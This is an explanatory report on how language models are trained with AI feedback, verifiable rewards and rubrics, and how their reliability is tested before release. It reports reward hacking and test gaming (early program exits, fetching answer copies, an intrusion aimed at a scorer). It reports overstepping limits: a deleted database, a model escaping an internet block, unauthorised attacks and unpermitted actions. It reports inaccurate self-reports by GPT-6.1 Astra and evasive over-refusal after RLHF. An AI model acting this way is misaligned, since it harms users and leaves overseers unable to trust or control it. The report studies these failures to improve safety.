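AI feedback follows the same procedure as RLHF but uses a model instead of a human rater. Anthropic tried this to correct evasiveness that its raters had caused. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the company's assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

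In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a "constitution" of about ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. The model criticised its own answer according to a principle drawn at random, rewrote it, and repeated this with other principles. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it named an app, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions of the answers.

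In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a stated principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of harm. Their instructions told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which counted against the older, evasive model. Still, the method fixed the evasiveness it was meant to fix. It also makes later changes cheaper, because a developer who rewrites a principle can have a model judge the whole dataset again without hiring anyone. People still chose the principles, in what Bai and colleagues call a fairly ad hoc way, and supplied all the judgements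 of helpfulness.

### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback directly. Using existing sets of paired answers, they trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2, a Google model. They then trained a small policy against each reward model and had people evaluate the results.

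| Human evaluation | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned starting model | 73 per cent | 71 per cent |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64 per cent | 63 per cent |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64 per cent) | 76 per cent | 88 per cent |
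| Estimated price per label | 0.67 dollars | 0.06 dollars |

People liked the two policies about equally when comparing their summaries and helpful replies. The AI price covers two GPT-4 queries at 2023 rates, and the human price comes from Google's list price for text labelling. At those prices, a million comparisons would cost 670,000 dollars if people made them and 60,000 dollars if a model did. Lambert's later estimate of under a cent per AI judgement would bring the model's total below 10,000 dollars.

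The reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately. On helpful replies, for example, they were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those trained on human labels. The policies turned out equally good, so a developer should judge cheaper labels by the model they produce and not only by their agreement with raters. Combining AI and human labels on summaries gave no improvement over human labels alone.

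Cheaper labels let a developer collect ten or a hundred times as many comparisons for the same money, though each tenfold increase still adds a little less than the one before. The extra comparisons only help to the extent that the judging model prefers answers that are really better.

### Errors inherited from the judge

A judging model can have biases that no human rater would share. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 56 per cent of cases, and the largest did so in 18 per cent. To counter this, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so each label took two queries.

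Most other biases in judging models are harder to cancel out. Some mistakes are particular to one human rater, so a second rater may catch them. A judging model tends to repeat a mistake on every similar answer, so buying more labels from it reinforces the mistake. In 2025 Li and colleagues found that judging models favoured models trained on their own output or on that of a closely related model. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues had several models check answers against a known solution. The models often accepted an answer that was only a colon or the words "Thought process:".

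Lee and colleagues warned that training can amplify such biases, and recommended trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a possibly biased substitute for human ones and describes recent work on using a few careful human judgements to correct many AI labels. This is a sensible use of a limited budget because the human judgements can show where the AI labels are wrong.

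AI feedback offers little direct help with the invented nap study. A judging model that has never seen the article is in the same position as a rater who doesn't look it up, and will probably rate the confident reply higher. Lee and colleagues noticed summaries in which the policy trained on human feedback invented a detail, such as the writer's age, and the one trained on AI feedback did not. But when they had people rank 70 pairs of summaries blind, the difference in accuracy, coverage and coherence was not statistically significant.

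### Checks that need no judge

For some tasks, a verifiable reward can replace the judge. A program gives an answer 1 point if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. Because the reward depends only on the result, a confident tone, extra length or agreement with the user does not increase it.

Many developers train on these rewards with an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

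$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, $\hat{A}_i$ is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one.

Scores on difficult mathematics rose steeply once developers trained models in this way. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 solved 74 per cent of that year's problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero had improved from 16 to 71 per cent on the same exam during training. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 reached 92 per cent.

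Human feedback doesn't explain these gains. GPT-4o had already been trained with it, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any human preference data, using only checks on the answer and its format. By comparison, the training that Hou and colleagues studied, which relied mostly on reward models, added 3 to 5 points on an easier mathematics test. The critics of 2023 may have been right about the limits of human feedback, but training on automatic checks got past those limits on these tasks.

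The cost also shifts from judging answers to computing and to creating tasks with reliable answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours of chip time. That was less than 4 per cent of the computation used for pretraining, and would cost about 200,000 dollars at 2 dollars an hour.

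### How the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring what further training of this kind adds. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it at intervals on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

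$C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. The table uses illustrative values of $R_0 = 30$ per cent, $A = 60$ per cent, $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 2{,}000$ hours and $B = 2$, which is close to the value for their best method.

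| Hours of chip time | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (per cent) | 36 | 45 | 54 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 59.9 |

Doubling the training from 2,000 to 4,000 hours adds 9 points, while doubling it from 16,000 to 32,000 adds less than half a point.

The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and method, so a developer can raise it. In one setup, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Longer answers and larger batches of prompts also raised it, though both slowed progress at first. A much larger model surpassed the small one's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Several other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one, so Khatri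 and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to the early part of a run before continuing it. They fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half.

Their curves show scores on problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped rising while scores on the held-back problems kept rising. Developers can't rely on long forecasts either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only after more training than most developers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits well. In mathematics, forecasts were very reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

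Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks developers will run out of affordable compute first. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* he compares training OpenAI's reasoning models for longer with letting them write more reasoning before each answer. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while 100 times as much computation per answer raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. At the rate shown for reinforcement learning, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take roughly 10,000 times as much training.

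Early increases in this training added little to total computation because it started from a very small amount. If it takes 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

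Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning often gives a better return than more training, but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axis had no numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to train efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, and better methods have appeared since. The best method from Khatri and colleagues had a slope more than twice as steep as standard GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale.

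The cost of long reasoning also falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, and Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell by about two thirds overall. It adds that the small models behind many such savings tend to be more brittle in use than their benchmark scores suggest.

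Epoch AI's objections weaken Ord's estimate more than his general point. Training with verifiable rewards raised scores well above what human feedback had achieved, but it also has diminishing returns.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An automatic check can also be wrong, and a model trained against it will learn to exploit its errors, just as it does with a reward model. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding model that learned to make a program exit before all its tests had run, which the grading software counted as a pass. The experiment in which Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests had a similar weakness.

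A model is most likely to learn to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest. Suppose 1 per cent of its attempts at any task pass the tests without solving the task. If 30 per cent are sound solutions, training that removes nearly all failing attempts leaves a model that cheats about 3 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent are sound, the same training leaves one that cheats about 91 per cent of the time. Developers should therefore read some of the passing answers to their hardest tasks before training on those tasks for long.

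In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

Even a correct check can encourage guessing. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reports that the model hallucinated on 33 per cent of questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16 per cent for o1. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48 per cent. But o3 answered 59 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 47 per cent for o1. If these are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor an invented one on 37 per cent of them, and o3 on 8 per cent. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, and that it needed more research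 to find out why.

A reward that treats "I don't know" as a failure would have this effect, for the reason Kalai and colleagues gave about benchmarks. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both versions of the training gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but an abstention scored −1 in one version and 0 in the other.

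GRPO compares answers to the same question, so under the three-way reward an abstention scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The model learns to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 when it was given retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last column is the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

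| Per cent of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| RLHF | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The three-way reward produced 8 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the reward for right answers only, and 29 fewer wrong ones. Without the documents, it produced 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. On the other model, Qwen 2.5, it also did better than the simpler approach of fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times in a row. Fine-tuning cut wrong answers to 11 per cent, but right answers fell from 23 per cent to 10. With the three-way reward, 13 per cent were wrong and 19 per cent were right.

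The model seems to have been able to recognise doubtful answers before training. Wei and colleagues sampled many answers from the original Llama model and took the most common one, which reduced errors and increased abstentions. Training only on correct answers almost eliminated the abstentions.

Three in ten of the answers the trained model attempts with documents are still wrong, and on the hardest of the four sets it gives slightly more wrong answers than right ones. A one-point penalty is too lenient for uses such as legal filings. A developer can raise it, but the model will then give fewer right answers.

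This training also needs questions with known answers. For the nap study, a developer could look up each citation in a database and give 1 point if the article is listed, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if the model responds that it can't name one. That would directly target invented articles, but a model could still earn the point by citing a real article that doesn't cover naps.

### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

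Judging whether the article supports the claim takes more than a lookup, and so does much of the work in law, medicine and writing. A rubric breaks such a judgement into separate conditions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents verifiable rewards as a special case of this approach, with one condition that a program can check. With several conditions, a developer can calculate the reward as a weighted average:

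$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets condition $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the condition's weight. A rubric for the nap question might give 5 points if no cited article is invented, 3 if a cited article supports the claim, 1 for addressing people over sixty and 1 for plain language. An answer that cites an invented article but meets the last two conditions scores 0.2. The answer "I know of no study for that age group" scores 0.7, and one that cites a real, relevant article scores 1.

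If the rubric omits the first condition and the grader accepts the invented article as real, that article scores 1 and the honest reply scores 0.4. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to choose the conditions. This brings back the human labour that automatic checks were supposed to save, and helps explain the data vendors' growing revenue. Bansal, Amer and colleagues build such expertise into the training of agents in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026).

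Expert labour goes further with rubrics than with comparisons. Suppose a lawyer who earns 100 dollars an hour spends three hours writing a rubric for each of 1,000 tasks, for 300,000 dollars in total. If the developer samples 16 answers to each task on each of ten passes through the data and scores them with the rubrics, the lawyer's work costs about 2 dollars for each of the 160,000 answers, compared with 50 dollars for each expert comparison in the earlier illustration.

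A program can confirm that an article exists, but a language model usually has to decide whether the article supports the claim. Lambert traces rubric rewards to the use of language models as judges, which also made cheap preference labels possible. Rubric rewards are therefore subject to the same judging mistakes, though these may be easier to find because a developer can check the verdict on each condition separately.

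Rubrics can also improve training where automatic checks already exist. A model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and a check on the final answer would still reward it. The review *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps. It also cites an experiment in which using verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It is less clear where the gains from rubrics level off, because Khatri and colleagues left structured rewards of this kind to future work.

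### Matching the signal to the failure

The table matches each kind of failure with the training signal that has the best experimental support so far. For two kinds of failure, no signal has strong support.

| Failure | Best-supported training signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in mathematics and code | Verifiable rewards | The model may learn to fool a faulty check |
| Invented facts | Three-way reward for right answers, abstentions and errors | Needs known answers and loses some right ones |
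| Harmful or evasive replies | AI feedback on written principles, with human comparisons for helpfulness | The judging model's biases carry over |
| Sycophancy | A reward based on sycophancy scores, as OpenAI used for GPT-5 | Only OpenAI's own measurements support it |
| Unclear or unhelpful writing | Human comparisons, or AI feedback at lower cost | Both can favour length and confidence |
| Errors in open-ended professional work | Expert-written rubrics, combined with verifiable rewards where possible | Needs expert time, and usually a judging model |
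| Different answers to the same question | None clearly; verifiable rewards raise the average success rate | A higher average can hide inconsistency |
| Unauthorised actions | None clearly | A check on the final result can miss how the model achieved it |

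## Testing whether a model is dependable enough to release

No training signal yet reliably removes inconsistent answers or unauthorised actions, so a developer has to measure how often they still occur before releasing a model. Average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose four-fifths of an airline's customer requests are for bookings and the rest are for refunds. Model A completes every booking and fails every refund, while model B fails one attempt in five at both. Each model completes 80 per cent of requests, but the airline can use model A for bookings and have its staff handle refunds. With model B, it would have to check every request.

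### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Accuracy is usually what researchers call pass@1, the chance that a model completes a task on a single attempt, averaged over all the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all $k$. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

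A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one success in four attempts (pass@4), but only a 41 per cent chance of four successes (pass^4). A programmer with a complete set of tests can run the model four times and keep a version that passes, so a high pass@4 is good enough. An airline that uses the model to issue refunds can't choose the correct attempt afterwards, so it needs a high pass^4.

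The probabilities of getting each step of a task right multiply together, as they do for the difficult decisions within one answer. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, because some tasks are harder than others. A model that has just failed a task is more likely than average to fail it again. Here are three ways for a model to average 80 per cent:

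| How the model averages 80 per cent | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task | 99.8 per cent | 41 per cent |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60 per cent of the time on the rest | 98.7 per cent | 56 per cent |
| It always succeeds on four tasks in five, and never on the fifth | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |

Raising the average accuracy to the fourth power gives the lowest pass^4 possible for that average. The true figure can be much higher, and a developer has to run each task several times to find it. Steps within a task can also depend on each other. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs have none, and a model that detects its mistakes may still finish the task correctly.

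### Repeated runs of current models

In *AI's Reliability Gap* (mid-2026), the blogger arachnemag collected results from ten recent benchmarks, several of which report repeated runs. In one of them, τ-bench Banking, a model answers bank customers' requests using 698 documents about products and rules. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed about 37 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and about 21 per cent on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 2 per cent on all four. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to complete some tasks nearly every time, and a bank could try to identify them.

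TaxBench, a set of real tax questions and documents, gives a different result. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78 per cent on a single attempt and 29 per cent when all five attempts had to succeed, which is what we would expect if it had the same chance of success on every task. Real tax questions are unlikely to be that uniform, so the second figure may have been calculated from the first instead of measured. If it was measured, the errors fall almost at random, and a tax adviser couldn't tell in advance which answers to check.

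arachnemag concludes that current models are not ready to do most knowledge work unsupervised. The benchmarks support this only for the tasks they contain, which are often harder than ordinary requests.

An easier task produced equally uneven results. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a clerical job from medical education. Each model had to read a 60-question endocrinology exam and fill in eight fields for every question, such as its chapter and difficulty. Each model did the task three times through its public website.

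Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in any run. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each had two perfect runs and returned nothing usable in the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one perfect run and refused the job twice. GPT-5.5 completed every run but filled in all eight fields correctly for only 26 per cent of questions, mostly because it shortened one of the fields.

Zhang and colleagues write that a test with a single run would have ranked Gemini among the best models, but there was only a one-in-three chance that the run would have been the good one. Some of the failures came from the service around the model. For example, the platform cut off Kimi K2.6 after six minutes because it had used up its allowance of tool calls, and human feedback would not change that limit.

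Repeated runs can't reveal an error that a model makes every time, because a consistent error looks like dependable behaviour. In the same study, four models were supposed to copy the examiner's label for the first question, but they changed it from the lowest expected level of knowledge to the highest. A developer would find this error only by comparing the output with the original.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

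In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed a broader definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The definition has four dimensions. Consistency means that the model gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it keeps working when the wording changes or a tool fails. Predictability means that its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that its failures do limited damage.

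Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agents ran on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or reading files. In the airline tasks, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

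Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. GPT-4o, a language model, checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

They measure consistency of outcomes as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

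where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large improvement |
| Calibration | Clear improvement, especially in Claude models |
| Broken rules | Fewer in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |
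| Coping with tool failures and changed formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with wide differences between models |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench; no better, or worse, on GAIA |
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Little improvement |

Better calibration does not always help a user decide which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user tell its successes from its failures. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that this weakness is common. The most accurate agent completed 80 per cent of tasks, but when one of its successes was compared with one of its failures, it had reported higher confidence in the success only 54 per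 cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, and the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The results depend heavily on the tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 63 per cent accuracy and 0.61 consistency on one benchmark, and 80 per cent and 0.84 on the other. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

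These are corrected figures. The February preprint's formula gave a task zero for consistency unless every attempt had the same outcome, so its consistency scores are too low.

The tracker lists no model released after May 2026, so it has no scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Princeton University's *HAL*, a larger leaderboard for agents, has paused adding new models. A developer choosing a model in October 2026 would have to run these tests itself.

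### Objections to the scores

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that 26 airline tasks are very few. They also ran each benchmark with only one set of software around the model, and different software might have changed the scores. They turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it, which could make those models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

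The choice of measures is also debatable, because a consistent agent may fail every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while GPT-5.5 has 0.71. A developer should look at pass^k first because it counts only successes. Consistency isn't always desirable either, because someone who asks for ideas wants different ones each time.

A model that is always right is also consistent, so some critics might say that reliability needs no separate measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their own account of the preprint, accept this for nearly perfect models. But they think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate before its reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

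They also concede that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect slower progress because they think going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. There isn't much evidence for either forecast yet.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't suit agents that might receive any request. A developer who has repaired one fault and knows what users will ask for can still use it, because they can state the conditions and count the failures.

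### A release test for a repaired failure

A developer that has trained its model to stop inventing citations should decide on an acceptable failure rate before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets. If users ask for 50,000 citations a month and the developer can tolerate 50 invented ones, the limit is 0.1 per cent.

This limit determines how many trials the developer needs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

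$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure to say with 95 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A model that failed exactly 0.1 per cent of the time would pass this test only one time in twenty. At the same confidence level, three perfect runs, as in the exam study, rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

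| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none may fail | If one may fail | If two may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 per cent | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

A test that allows no failures will reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the permitted maximum, has a 55 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. It has an 87 per cent chance of completing 6,300 trials with no more than two failures. The developer also has to choose between these tests in advance.

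The trials also have to be independent. Asking for the nap study 3,000 times would measure the failure rate for one question. If the developer runs $n$ trials by repeating each prompt $m$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same prompt, the trials are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 prompts, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 trials are worth about 545, and seeing no failures supports only a rate below about 0.55 per cent. The developer should therefore run most prompts once, and use a smaller set of repeated prompts to estimate pass^k.

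As in the retest after a repair, the prompts should be new to the model and include rewordings and subjects that the repair didn't cover. They should also resemble what users will ask. Rabanser and colleagues wrote their rewordings the way people type, with abbreviations, missing words and spelling mistakes. The developer must also keep the answers out of the model's reach. While revising their study, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had often gone straight to websites hosting copies of the GAIA answers, so they blocked those sites and removed the answers from a file the agents could open.

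A test also depends on how many failures the checker recognises. If the checker catches a share $d$ of them and sees none in $n$ trials, the result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below $3/(nd)$. If a rater notices 60 per cent of invented references, 3,000 clean trials support a rate below 0.17 per cent. If the rater notices only a tenth, as the crowdworkers did with assertive answers, the same trials support a rate below 1 per cent. Searching a database for the references costs little, but having experts check whether the articles support the claims would cost 150,000 dollars for 3,000 trials, at 50 dollars a judgement.

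Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-managing agents, both 80 per cent accurate. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other occasionally deletes documents permanently. In a real case, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

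Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A developer should likewise set a much lower limit for severe failures than for minor ones, but testing alone may be unable to show that a model meets it. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure. The practical alternative is to make the severe failure impossible, for example by not giving the model permission to delete files.

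The developer should also set limits on side effects, such as a maximum drop in correct answers on ordinary tasks and a maximum rise in refusals of questions the old model answered.

If the model fails, the developer needs new prompts for the next test. Once the developer has read the failures and trained the model against them, results on the old prompts no longer indicate how it will handle new requests. The developer also can't keep retesting the same model until it passes, because it could pass by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each 3,000-trial test and a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

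### Repairing again, restricting use or withholding the model

A developer whose model fails the test can train it further on human feedback, release it for limited uses or withhold it. More training makes sense if the failures are easy to recognise and became rarer in the last round. If the failure rate hardly changed, the developer should find out why before paying for more human comparisons.

Restricting the model works best when a person reviews its output before it has any effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone. Many companies already limit their agents this way. A study by Pan and colleagues, cited by arachnemag, found in early 2026 that 68 per cent of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

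A reviewer can catch only what appears in a model's own reports or in its records. This was a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Supervising such a model through its own reports would have been a weak safeguard.

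Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The change might have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

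Other models also tend to continue when they should ask. arachnemag describes a benchmark, Human-in-Loop-Bench, that gave models three attempts at each programming or database task. With complete instructions, they succeeded at least once on 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers removed or contradicted a necessary detail, success fell to between 4 and 24 per cent, even though the models could have asked a simulated user for the correct information.

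OpenAI's reported decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release contrasts with its handling of the 2025 GPT-4o update, which it released despite its testers' unease and then withdrew. This time the company tested for the fault and acted on the results before release. But the press accounts give no failure rates, numbers of trials or thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set a threshold beforehand. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that likewise says only that the model didn't meet safety standards.

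OpenAI decided not to release this version. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company plans to train the base model further with reinforcement learning and use it in later GPT-6 models. Reports up to 29 September mention no new release date.

The extra training may also have had to wait because OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when another OpenAI model got round a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The pause was still in force when the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out.

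The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released, has a similar fault. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, it was more likely than two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack targets without authorisation.
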